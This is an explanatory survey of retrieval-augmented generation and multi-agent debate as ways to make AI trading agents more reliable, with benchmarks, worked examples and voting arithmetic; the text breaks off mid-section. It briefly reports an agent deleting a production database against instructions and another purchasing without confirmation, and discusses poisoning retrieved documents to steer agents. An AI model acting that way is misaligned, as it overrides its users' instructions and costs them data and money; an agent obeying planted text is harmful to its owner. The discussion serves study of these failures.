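# Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Multi-Agent Debate for More Reliable Decisions by AI Agents, 2025 to 2026

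## What retrieval and debate are, and why they might make an agent more reliable

Retrieval-augmented generation and multi-agent debate are two techniques for getting better answers from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG, or simply retrieval), software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, the text the model responds to. In multi-agent debate (debate, for short), several instances of a model answer the same question, read what the others wrote and revise their answers over one or more rounds. An aggregator, which may be a majority count, an average or another model acting as judge, then turns the final answers into one decision.

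Researchers designed both techniques for answering questions. Developers now use them in agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as placing an order or sending a payment, and carries them out through tools. Mistakes do more harm in agents than in question answering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database against its instructions, and how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

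Trading is a natural place to study such agents because every decision ends in an action with a price. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes the basic design. For each decision, a program writes a prompt containing market data and recent news, and the model replies with trades to make. The program then passes these to a broker, or to a simulator if no real money is involved. Thousands of agents already trade their users' money, and research systems such as TradingAgents divide the work of a trading firm among several agents.

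An invented example helps distinguish the ideas. An agent manages $100,000 for its owner. At 16:05 New York time, five minutes after the stock market closes, a manufacturer called Harrow Pumps reports quarterly profit of $1.10 a share, compared with the $1.00 analysts had expected. In its press release, the company calls the quarter a record. In its filing with the regulator, it discloses that 20 cents of the profit per share came from the one-time sale of a warehouse and that management expects lower sales next year. The agent can trade at the next morning's opening price at the earliest. It must decide whether to buy Harrow stock, and how much, or keep the money in cash.

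### Where the two techniques came from

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave retrieval-augmented generation its name. A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it cannot easily take in new facts or show where an answer came from, and it sometimes makes facts up. Lewis and colleagues added an external memory, an index of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever picked the few passages that best matched a question, and a second model used them to write the answer. The system's operator can replace the index when facts change, without retraining the model, and can inspect the passages behind an answer. The trading agent needs a similar external store because a model trained before this afternoon cannot contain Harrow's results. Its store would hold press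 releases, filings and news.

Debate among language models came three years after retrieval-augmented generation. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of one model answer a question separately. Software then pasted each copy's answer into the prompts of the others, with a request for an updated response, and repeated the step. Most of their experiments used three copies and two rounds. In one example, the task was to count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and another 595, which is correct. Given the other solution, the first copy corrected its count of the rubies but still got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. It reached 595 a round later.

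The word "debate" has since come to cover many arrangements. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. Some researchers expect the debaters to reach a consensus, some do not, and some put a judge in charge. For their review, Motger and colleagues required at least two AI agents that discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds.

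### Methods that resemble debate

A plain vote is the method most similar to debate and the alternative that takes the least compute. Language models choose their words with some randomness, so one model can give different answers to the same question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 answers at a time and kept the most common one, a method they named self-consistency. They reasoned that correct lines of thought, however different, should end in the same answer more often than faulty ones do. No answer influences another, so if the trading agent considers Harrow ten times and seven runs end in "buy", the vote is to buy, even if the other three runs found the warehouse sale that the seven overlooked. The method also needs answers from a fixed set, such as buy, hold or sell, because free-form recommendations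 rarely match word for word.

Dividing labour among specialists also involves several agents, but each has a different job. One summarises the news on Harrow, another works through the filing, a third looks at the price history, and a fourth decides. In *MADBench*, a benchmark for the security of debate, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from debate, which puts several agents on the same task in the hope that one will catch another's error. In a pure division of labour, only one agent reads the filing, so if it misses the warehouse sale, no other agent has the information to correct it. The two designs can easily be combined by having the specialists debate at the end.

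A single model can also criticise its own work. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, comment on it and use the comments to rewrite it, up to four times. The trading agent might draft an order to buy, look for problems in it and then revise it. Unlike debate, this method provides no second, separately produced answer whose disagreement with the first could signal an error. The two methods differ only in degree when all the debaters are copies of the same model, since copies tend to overlook the same things.

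In an older line of research, "debate" means a way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. In their example, one agent proposes a holiday in Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point about the passport, not weigh every reason for or against Bali. The game was meant for training. Agents that can win only by convincing the judge should learn to be honest, provided that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

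Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish such debate before a judge from the round-robin discussions of Du and colleagues. Researchers continue to test it with people and weaker models as judges, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The trading agent's debaters are peers trying to find the best decision, and nobody rewards them for winning. A finding that strong debaters help a weak judge therefore does not show that peers correct one another. The finding is more relevant when a judge model makes a trading system's final decision.

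### Five properties of a reliable agent

Engineers do not treat reliability as a single quantity. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and the car industry, Rabanser and colleagues split the reliability of agents into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and safety, by which they mean limits on the harm a failure does. They measure all four separately from accuracy, and they leave deliberate attacks out. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory: whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can govern them. For an agent that looks things up, debates and then spends money, five properties are worth keeping apart:

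- Correct answers. The agent gets the facts and their meaning right. Without the warehouse, Harrow earned $0.90 a share and fell short of the forecast.
- The same decision on repeated runs. Given the same documents and prices, the agent does the same thing each time. Rabanser and colleagues score this for each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on half its runs scores 0. One that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails.
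- Calibration. The agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that orders it gives with 80 percent confidence turn out well about 80 percent of the time. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, a benchmark for trading agents on Chinese stocks, require a confidence between 0 and 1 with every order in order to check this.
- Resistance to false input. A forged or manipulative document does not change the decision.
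- Good results of the action. Over many trades the owner ends up better off, and the trades that go wrong do limited damage.

An agent can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose the agent reads only the press release and buys Harrow on all ten runs. It is perfectly consistent, but wrong about the company every time. With the filing in its prompt, it might judge the profit correctly on nine runs out of ten but report 99 percent confidence on all ten, so its owner cannot tell which run to distrust. Another agent might report 55 percent confidence in its trades and be right 55 percent of the time, which makes it well calibrated but barely more accurate than a coin flip. An agent with an excellent record on genuine documents may still buy at once in response to a forged announcement of a takeover bid for Harrow.

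A trade can make money even when the judgement behind it was poor, and good judgement can miss a gain. The agent may correctly conclude that the underlying profit disappointed and stay in cash, only for the stock to climb 6 percent the next morning because other investors had feared worse. An agent that misread the filing and bought the stock would have made money. One trade is therefore little evidence of an agent's judgement, so investors assess a long series of trades using several measures.

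### Measuring what the trades earned

The table gives returns, in percent, for two invented agents, A and B, over four quarters in which cash in the bank earns 1 percent a quarter.

| | Returns by quarter | Whole year | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Market exposure (beta) | Alpha per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | +9, −7, +5, +5 | +11.8 | 0.33 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent A | +13, −11, +7, +7 | +15.1 | 0.33 | 11 | 1.5 | 0 |
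| Agent B | +6, −2, +4, +4 | +12.4 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.5 | +1 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (here the 1 percent on cash), divided by the standard deviation of the returns, which measures their volatility. Agent A averaged 4 percent a quarter, 3 percentage points more than cash, with a standard deviation of 9 percent, so its ratio is 3/9, or 0.33. Agent B averaged 2 percentage points more than cash with a standard deviation of 3 percent, so its ratio is 0.67. These ratios are quarterly, and annualising them, as is usual in published work, would double them. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, warns that the measure penalises large gains as much as large losses, that it suits only returns with a roughly normal distribution, and that negative values are uninformative.

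Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in a portfolio's value from a peak to a later low. Agent A started with $100 and had $113 after the first quarter and $100.57 after the second, a fall of 11 percent. An owner who might need the money at short notice, or who would lose patience and sell at the bottom, may care more about this number than about the average.

Market exposure and alpha answer the question of where the return came from. The usual method fits an equation to the agent's record:

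agent's return above cash = alpha + beta × market's return above cash + an unexplained remainder

Beta measures an agent's exposure to the market, and alpha is the agent's average return beyond what that exposure would have earned. *CSTrader* (2026), a testbed for agents that trade virtual assets, credits both measures to work by Jensen in 1968. In the first quarter, the market earned 8 percent more than cash and agent A earned 12 percent more than cash, or 1.5 times as much. The ratio is the same in every other quarter, so A's alpha is zero. The owner could have matched A's returns exactly without an agent by borrowing at the cash rate and holding 1.5 times as much of an index fund. Agent B returned 6 percent in the first quarter, while a portfolio half in the index fund and half in cash would have returned 5 percent. B beat that portfolio by one percentage point in each of the four quarters.

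Agent A thus made more money, but only agent B did anything that could reflect skill. B's result doesn't prove skill, because real returns never fit the equation so neatly and luck can easily produce an alpha of this size over four quarters. Wang and Zhu and colleagues also separate out exposure to styles of stock, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners, since an agent that leans towards a style earns whatever that style earns. This matters for debate because if arguing only makes the agents bolder, so that they hold more stock, their return will rise in a good year even if they choose companies no better than before.

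### Six premises

Giving the trading agent both retrieval and debate seems sensible. The agent looks up the filing, several instances argue over it, and the agent acts on the view that survives criticism. The case for doing this depends on six separate premises, and some could be false while others hold. If debate added nothing to a vote, a builder could drop it and keep retrieval. If better analysis did not lead to better trades, neither technique would help the owner.

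1. The agent's mistakes come from information it lacks. This is plainly so for Harrow's profit figure, which did not exist when the model was trained. But a model may have the whole filing in its prompt and still count the warehouse sale as ordinary business, or subtract wrongly. Search cannot repair an error of that kind.

2. Retrieval brings that information and the model uses it. The search may return five articles that repeat the press release and miss the page of the filing that mentions the warehouse. Or the right page reaches the prompt and the model follows the cheerful headline anyway. Lewis and colleagues trained their retriever and their answering model together, so that each adapted to the other. A builder who connects a ready-made model to a separate search engine gets no such adjustment.

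3. Exchanging arguments adds something that counting independent answers does not. Suppose two of three agents want to buy and the third has noticed that 20 cents of the profit will not recur. A vote buys the stock. In a debate the third agent can show the others the passage. Du and colleagues made a stronger claim as well, that agents who all start with a wrong answer can reach the right one by criticising each other's reasoning. No count of the original answers could do that. Debate also costs more, since every agent has to read and rewrite in every round, and the fair rival is a vote that may use the same amount of computation.

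4. The agents' mistakes stay different enough for exchange to expose them. The arithmetic of voting shows how much hangs on this. Three agents that are each right 70 percent of the time, and err independently, produce a correct majority 78.4 percent of the time. If they always err together, the figure remains 70. Debate has the same weakness, because an error that every agent shares meets no objection. Copies of one model that read the same press release are poor candidates for independence. And agents that begin with different views may give them up too early, changing their answers to match their peers without a better reason, which is called conformity.

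5. A better-supported judgement yields a better action. "Harrow's underlying profit fell short" is a statement about a company. An order to buy or sell is a bet that the current price is wrong, and by the next morning thousands of other investors have read the same filing. The agent must also choose how much to risk and pay the costs of trading. Medicine and law have gaps of their own between a correct finding and the right thing to do about it, but no market that moves as soon as others learn the finding.

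6. All this holds when someone feeds the system false material. An agent that searches for documents can find whatever others have placed there, including a forged press release or text written to steer a model. Placing such text where an agent will retrieve it is known as poisoning. Debate could help, if one agent has seen the genuine filing and exposes the forgery. It could also do harm, by carrying a false claim from the one agent that retrieved it to all the others, now with an argument attached.

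## How retrieval supplies evidence, and when the evidence is enough

A retrieval system selects a few passages from thousands, and the trading agent's assessment of Harrow Pumps depends on that selection. The agent's mistakes may come from missing information (premise 1), and retrieval may supply that information in a form the model uses (premise 2). Either premise can fail at several points between the filing and the answer.

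### From a filing to a cited answer

Before the system takes any questions, a program splits every document into chunks, like the 100-word passages of Lewis and colleagues. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), splits the filings at the section headings the SEC prescribes, producing 15,311 chunks that average 2,649 words. Chunk size is a compromise, because a short chunk can separate a row of figures from the heading that gives its year and unit, while a long one covers so many subjects that it matches no question closely.

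An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When a question comes in, the same model turns it into a vector *q*, and software compares *q* with the vector *d* of every chunk by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (√(*q*₁² + … + *q*ₙ²) × √(*d*₁² + … + *d*ₙ²))

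The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each vector had only three numbers, with (2, 1, 2) for the question, (1, 2, 2) for a press release and (0, 0, 3) for a table from the filing. Each vector has length 3, so the press release scores (2 + 2 + 4)/(3 × 3), or 0.89, and the table scores 6/9, or 0.67. A high score means that the text is about similar things, but the text may still be false or fail to answer the question.

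Keyword search is an older method, and its standard formula, BM25, ranks chunks higher when they contain the question's own words, giving rare words more weight. Jiang and colleagues found that BM25 placed the right chunk in its top five for 33.4 percent of questions about a single filing, against 20.2 percent for vectors from a finance-specific embedding model. Exact matching suits these questions because they contain years and accounting terms. Vectors did better on questions that compared companies, which often describe the same thing in different words. They retrieved evidence on several companies in 23.8 percent of cases, against 10.4 percent for BM25. Merging the two rankings with equal weight lowered the single-filing figure to 12.5 percent, below either method alone, because the two methods retrieved almost entirely different chunks.

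The software keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores. Many systems first pass a longer list to a reranker, a model that reads the question and a chunk together and scores the pair again. This takes more computation than comparing stored vectors, so builders run it only on that list. The software then numbers the selected chunks and puts them in the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them and cite the number of the chunk behind each claim. A reader can then open the cited passage, though the model may still cite one that does not support the claim.

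### When the right table ranks sixth

Suppose the agent asks whether Harrow's underlying profit per share beat the forecast, and the system uses *k* = 5. The invented scores below show how the search could go.

| Rank | Chunk | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press release: record quarter, profit of $1.10 a share | 0.84 |
| 2 | News article repeating the release | 0.82 |
| 3 | Second news article repeating the release | 0.81 |
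| 4 | Analysts' forecast of $1.00 a share | 0.79 |
| 5 | Press release for the previous quarter | 0.76 |
| 6 | Filing, table of per-share items: gain on disposal of property, $0.20 | 0.74 |

From the top five chunks, the model concludes that profit beat the forecast by 10 cents. Those chunks omit the warehouse gain because the table that shows it ranks sixth, missing the top five by 0.02. The table ranks lower because it is mostly figures, and its decisive row doesn't contain the words "underlying" or "forecast", which appear often in the articles.

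Setting *k* to 6 would fix retrieval for this question, and so would using a reranker that took the top 20 chunks and scored a gain on property as relevant to underlying profit. A reranker given only the top five could not help, because it can only reorder the chunks it is given.

Near misses of this kind are fairly common. When Jiang and colleagues looked at the top ten chunks instead of the top five, BM25's success rate on single-filing questions rose to 41.2 percent, so the right chunk ranked between sixth and tenth for about one question in thirteen. Reranking raised the top-five success rate to 39.8 percent. But for more than half of the questions, the right chunk was not in the top ten, and retrieving ten chunks of this size instead of five adds about 13,000 words of mostly irrelevant text to the prompt.

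### Search run by an agent

The pipeline described so far searches once, using the user's wording. An agent can instead plan several queries, read the results and search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026), a Google product announcement, describes such a system. One component breaks the request into parts, another writes search queries for each part, and the system drafts an answer from the results. Another component then compares the request, the draft and the retrieved passages. If something is missing, it identifies what is missing and triggers another search.

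For Harrow, the plan would list the reported profit, the forecast and any one-time items. The first search retrieves the profit and the forecast, but the check finds no passage on one-time items. The agent then searches for "gain on disposal" or "sale of property", and the table that ranked sixth for the original question now ranks first. The agent stops when the check passes or it reaches its search limit. Google's system answered 90.1 percent of 824 multi-step questions correctly while choosing among four document collections, three of which were irrelevant. However, Google was testing its own product, and it used general-knowledge questions rather than questions about filings.

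Deciding when to stop searching is difficult, and a longer search is not necessarily better. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as search agents on 123 financial research tasks, giving each the same tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62 tool calls per task and earned 86 percent of the available points, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 24 calls and earned 88 percent. In *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a month-long test of agents trading with simulated money, another model rated how four of the agents used their tools. The four scored 0.81 to 0.91 out of 1 for gathering enough information, but only 0.58 to 0.73 for efficiency.

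Agents also sometimes skip the search and go straight to sources recalled from training. In *FrontierFinance*, a benchmark of investment research, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) found that models that did this with financial sources ran into far more broken web addresses. The resulting error messages took up space in the prompt.

### Missing, outdated, conflicting and insufficient evidence

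When the search misses a passage, nothing in the prompt shows that it is missing. The five chunks on Harrow read like a complete account, and only someone who knows that filings list one-time gains would notice the omission. The problem is worst for questions about several companies. For 57.6 percent of them, the retrieval systems that Jiang and colleagues tested found no evidence on at least one of the companies named, so the model had to compare a company it had read about with one it had not.

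Outdated passages are harder to spot, because companies reuse wording from one filing to the next, and last year's paragraph matches a question about as well as this year's. Keyword search has an advantage because it can match the year itself. On questions that track one company over time, BM25 found evidence from the right year 94.3 percent of the time, against 74.7 percent for the finance vectors. A builder can do better still by storing each chunk's date and filtering on it before scoring. The model can also mix up dates that retrieval got right. In one case Jiang and colleagues describe, it recalled two correct shares of revenue, 70 and 65 percent, but attached each to the wrong year. Another benchmark, also named *FrontierFinance* (2026), gives a zero to work that uses the wrong filing or fiscal period, however good the analysis.

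Sources can conflict because one is wrong, because a company has restated its figures, or because they measure different things. Harrow's $1.10 and $0.90 are both correct, but only one includes the warehouse. Choosing the figure that appears in the most passages would be unreliable, because three of the five retrieved passages repeat the same press release. The finance experts who built *FinFIRST* ranked 138 sources by authority, with statutory and company documents first, and settled disagreements over reference answers by "the strongest available evidence rather than by majority vote". Other researchers have had agents debate conflicting documents, with each agent defending the one it was given.

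Evidence can also be relevant, current and consistent without settling the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a question and its retrieved text as having sufficient context if and only if some plausible answer exists given the information in the text. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it enough. Applying the definition does not require knowing the correct answer, so a system can check sufficiency while it is running. However, false text can also be sufficient, as when a forged announcement of a takeover price fully answers a question about the size of the bid.

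A model without enough evidence should decline to answer (abstain). Joren and colleagues took 115 difficult questions with accompanying text, had people label whether the text was sufficient, and recorded what each model did.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text | Correct, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
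| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

Only 52 of the questions had insufficient text, so Gemini's 40.4 percent is 21 wrong answers and GPT-4o's 15.4 percent is 8. With so few questions, the ranking of the models is uncertain. The finding that all three often answered when they should have declined is much more certain, because the same behaviour appeared on three larger sets of questions.

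Retrieval made the models less likely to decline questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without retrieval and 52 percent with it. Much of that drop is desirable, because retrieval made many of the questions answerable, but wrong answers also increased in some cases. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Google's smaller model Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly with no retrieved text and 66.1 percent wrongly with insufficient text. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm, because the questions with insufficient text are probably harder than average. Still, a few passages on the right subject seem to make a model more likely to answer a question it would have declined without them.

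Blocking every answer that lacks sufficient evidence would throw away many correct ones. On the larger question sets, the leading models were right on 35 to 62 percent of questions with insufficient text. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, sometimes the passage supplied the one link they lacked, and sometimes they guessed between two options. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to estimate the risk of a wrong answer, and let the system answer only when that risk was below a chosen level. With this method, the share of given answers that were correct rose by 2 to 10 percent. On one set of questions, training a small model on examples that end in "I don't know" reduced its abstentions from 11.8 percent to about 2 percent and raised its wrong answers from 59 to about 75 percent.

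Those models date from 2024, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. In 2026, *FinFIRST* found that 17.5 percent of its 15 agents' correct answers lacked complete supporting evidence, with rates from 8.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34.6 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Every question in it has an answer, so these figures don't measure how often a current model answers when it should decline. A trading agent can easily decline by leaving the money in cash, but its builder still has to decide how much doubt is enough to hold back an order.

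### Results on filings and financial research

The cleanest test of premise 1 is to give a model the right passages and count the remaining errors. Jiang and colleagues did this with 7,500 questions. GPT-5 with web search gave fully correct answers to 43.0 percent of questions about a single filing, 43.6 percent of those comparing companies and 43.5 percent of those following a company over time. When GPT-5 had to rely on retrieved chunks, its best results on samples of 500 questions of each type were 26.2, 10.8 and 18.8 percent. Human experts with the right passages scored 92.4, 82.7 and 85.9 percent.

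GPT-5 gave between a third and three quarters fewer correct answers when evidence was missing, and it still did far worse than the experts when it had all the evidence. The grading was strict, and another 41 percent of GPT-5's single-filing answers were partly right. The retrieval was also basic, with one search per question and small, freely available embedding models.

*FinRCA-Bench* (2026) sorted 437 cases of root-cause analysis in finance by where any error arose. In 95 cases the error arose because retrieval missed evidence the model needed, and in only 15 because the model reasoned wrongly from sufficient evidence. This supports premise 1. But the model gave 254 of its 318 correct answers without sufficient evidence, so a builder who looked only at accuracy would miss that retrieval had failed in most cases.

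Newer agents that search repeatedly do much better at finding information. *FinFIRST* awards separate points for finding the figures, using proper sources, and calculating and giving the final answer. In one task, an agent must add up Meta's four quarterly figures for advertising revenue in the United States and Canada, which total $85.278 billion, and divide the sum by $117.70 billion, an industry report's figure for American social media advertising. The correct answer is 72.45 percent. Half of the points for this task are for the figures, 20 percent for identifying the two sources, and 30 percent for the arithmetic and the answer. The table gives results for five of the 15 models, in percent.

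| Model | Tasks with every criterion met | Finding information | Using proper sources | Calculation and answer | Correct answers without full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 87 | 89 | 82 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 89 | 90 | 83 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 85 | 71 | 78 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49 | 77 | 72 | 56 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 45 | 81 | 67 | 73 | 35 |

All 15 models scored 5 to 22 points lower on calculation than on finding information, whereas in *Fin-RATE* retrieval was the main bottleneck. The two tests use different questions, models and grading, so the contrast can't show how much of the improvement comes from repeated searching. It does fit the idea that once the evidence is in the prompt, the remaining difficulty is mostly in using it. Results from *FinSAgent* (2026), a retrieval system for SEC filings, also fit this idea. It made fewer errors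 than its rivals on two sets of questions. On one set, it made about 26 errors, 15 percent of which were errors of numerical precision, a category absent from its rivals' errors.

The most common mistakes in using evidence are simple. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) describes models that opened the right table but read the wrong row, found the right company but the wrong period, or repeated a trend from the text without checking it against the figures. Jiang and colleagues describe a model that credited the company Cadiz with another company's improvement in cash, when Cadiz's own cash position had worsened. An error like that reverses the investment conclusion, even though the answer still reads fluently.

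Research is much harder for AI agents than looking up a figure. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, a test of financial analysts' work, Claude Opus 4.7 led in May 2026 with 64.4 percent, and models did best on simple retrieval. Zhang and colleagues consider plain data extraction largely solved and wrote 220 broader requests, with 11,543 criteria for marking the answers. Claude Fable 5 met 49.2 percent of the criteria and the open-weight Kimi K3 met 46.4 percent. Samaya AI, the researchers' own company, scored 56.0 percent with its in-house system, so that figure calls for some caution. The best systems reached only 33 percent on screening the market for companies that fit a description and 39 percent on research into whole sectors. An agent that has to choose what to buy from the entire market must do both tasks.

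Premise 1 therefore holds for some mistakes, and for fewer as search improves. It clearly holds for facts newer than the model and for details deep in a filing. Premise 2 fails often enough in both search and reading that builders should measure the two separately. Good answers about filings do not guarantee good trades, and some trading agents have earned just as much without news headlines.

### Looking up the agent's own past decisions

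An agent can also retrieve from a record of its own experience. Once the result of a trade is known, the model writes a short lesson, such as "after a record quarter, check for one-time gains before buying". An embedding model turns the lesson into a vector. When the agent makes later decisions, the system looks up the lessons most similar to the current situation, as it would look up chunks of a filing.

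Someone can check a filing's author and date, but the only evidence for a lesson is the result of the trade behind it, which is a bad guide to the lesson's value. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) found that when agents credit a lesson with the outcome of the decision that used it, they are mostly recording what the market did. Across four test settings, this credit had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the return of the equal-weight portfolio, which splits the money evenly among all assets, and almost no correlation with what the lesson itself had changed.

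Their remedy is a small experiment at every decision. The system retrieves four lessons and has the model draft the decision eight times, each time with a different subset of them: none, all four, or one of the six possible pairs. Every lesson appears in four of the eight drafts. Once the outcome is known, its contribution is

contribution = average result of the drafts with the lesson − average result of the drafts without it

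where the result is the portfolio's return less trading costs and a penalty for risk. Suppose that in a good month the drafts with a lesson average 5.2 percent and those without it 5.0. In a bad month the averages are −4.8 and −5.0. Ordinary credit would rate the lesson brilliant and then terrible, while its contribution is 0.2 points both times. All eight drafts meet the same market, so the market's move largely drops out of the subtraction.

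A lesson's measured contribution in any one month is mostly noise because the model's drafts vary by chance. MemTrial therefore pools the estimates over time and across similar lessons. Before each decision, it predicts which of the retrieved lessons will help, and afterwards it compares the prediction with their measured contributions. It acts on its estimates only after at least ten comparisons, and only if the predictions have beaten chance at the 5 percent significance level. Until then, it stays close to a cautious reference, which on real markets is the equal-weight portfolio.

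When Wu and colleagues planted useful and misleading lessons in a simulation, the estimates identified them well and the system came to rely on them. With real market data, the system trusted its memory in at most 0.6 percent of decisions on two of the three benchmarks. On the third it did so in 15 percent of decisions, with no gain over the cautious alternative. The lessons detectably changed results on about 85 percent of days on one benchmark, but what had helped in the past did not predict what would help next.

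MemTrial finished within 2.2 percent of the equal-weight portfolio on the two benchmarks where it almost never relied on its memory, while the best of the other agents that learn from experience fell 15 to 38 percent behind. The paper attributes this to the cautious fallback, which brought every rival system to within 1 percent of MemTrial when added to it. It concludes that "gains from memory on real markets remain to be shown".

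In the *LIVEMACE* trial, models used the same memory very differently. From mid-April to mid-May 2026, agents built on five models traded cryptocurrencies and American stocks every four hours with simulated money. Each model ran one account with memory and one without. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one lesson, which was to avoid chasing Bitcoin or Ether when they are near a recent high and have risen quickly. The recent high rose as prices did, so the rule kept applying, and in 88 percent of the decisions that Zhao and colleagues analysed, the model concluded that it had nothing new worth storing. Gemini 3.1 Pro stored 93 lessons but scored lowest for using them well, while Grok 4.20 stored 12 and scored highest.

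All five models had smaller losses in their worst periods with memory than without it. With memory, returns were 1.9 and 2.9 percentage points higher for two models and 1.3 to 6.5 points lower for the other three. Each model had only one pair of accounts and traded for a single month, so luck could explain much of this. The pattern is also consistent with the lessons mainly leading the agents to hold smaller positions, which would reduce losses on bad days even if the agents had learned nothing about which assets to buy.

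## How debate works, and whether it beats a simple vote

Developers add debate to catch the mistakes a model makes even when its prompt contains the right passages. Premise 3 is that exchanging arguments catches these mistakes better than counting independent answers. In most experiments, a simple vote did as well as debate with less computation. Debate did better on some harder tasks, usually by a few percentage points.

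### Propose, debate, decide

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) describe the standard debate procedure in three steps, for *N* agents, a question *x* and *R* rounds.

1. Propose. Each agent *i* answers *x* without seeing the other answers. Call its answer *y*(*i*, 0).
2. Debate. In each round *t* from 1 to *R*, every agent revises its answer: *y*(*i*, *t*) = *D*(*x*; the answers *y*(*j*, *t* − 1) of all agents *j* that *i* can see, itself included).
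3. Decide. The aggregator *V* turns the last answers into one decision: *V*(*y*(1, *R*), …, *y*(*N*, *R*)).

The update rule *D* is another call to the model. Its prompt contains the question, the agent's own last response, its peers' full responses and a request to use them "carefully as additional advice". The procedure doesn't specify how much weight a peer's argument should get. If *R* is 0, the agents never see each other's answers and the procedure is a plain vote.

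Debate designs differ in which agents read each other's answers. Each agent may read all the others or only a few neighbours, or one central agent may read every answer and write the revised one. Agents usually revise at the same time, so they can swap positions. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents had to name the feeling of having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". In the next round all three switched answers, so "laughter" became the majority answer although no agent had contributed a new fact.

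### What a debate costs

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the question about Harrow and the retrieved passages together take 3,000 tokens, and each answer takes 400. In a round of debate, each of three agents rereads the 3,000 tokens and reads three answers, which comes to 4,200 tokens per agent.

| | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total tokens |
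|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 3,000 | 400 | 3,400 |
| Three first answers | 3 | 9,000 | 1,200 | 10,200 |
| One round of debate | 3 | 12,600 | 1,200 | 13,800 |
| Whole debate, two rounds | 9 | 34,200 | 3,600 | 37,800 |

The debate uses about 11 times as many tokens as one answer, so an equal-budget comparison should be with a vote among 11 independent answers, not with one answer or a vote among three. Adding agents increases token use quickly, because each of *N* agents reads *N* answers in every round.

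Papers count debate rounds differently. Choi and colleagues start counting after the first answers, as the table does. Zhang and colleagues count the first answers as a round, so their three agents make six calls in two rounds, not the nine that the table's method would give.

### Why a vote helps

Recall that a majority of three is right 78.4 percent of the time if each answer is right 70 percent of the time and errors are independent. That is the chance that all three answers are right or exactly two are:

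0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same calculation gives 83.7 percent for a majority of five. The table extends it to other cases, in percent.

| Each answer right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| 55 | 57.5 | 59.3 | 63.3 |
| 40 | 35.2 | 31.7 | 24.7 |

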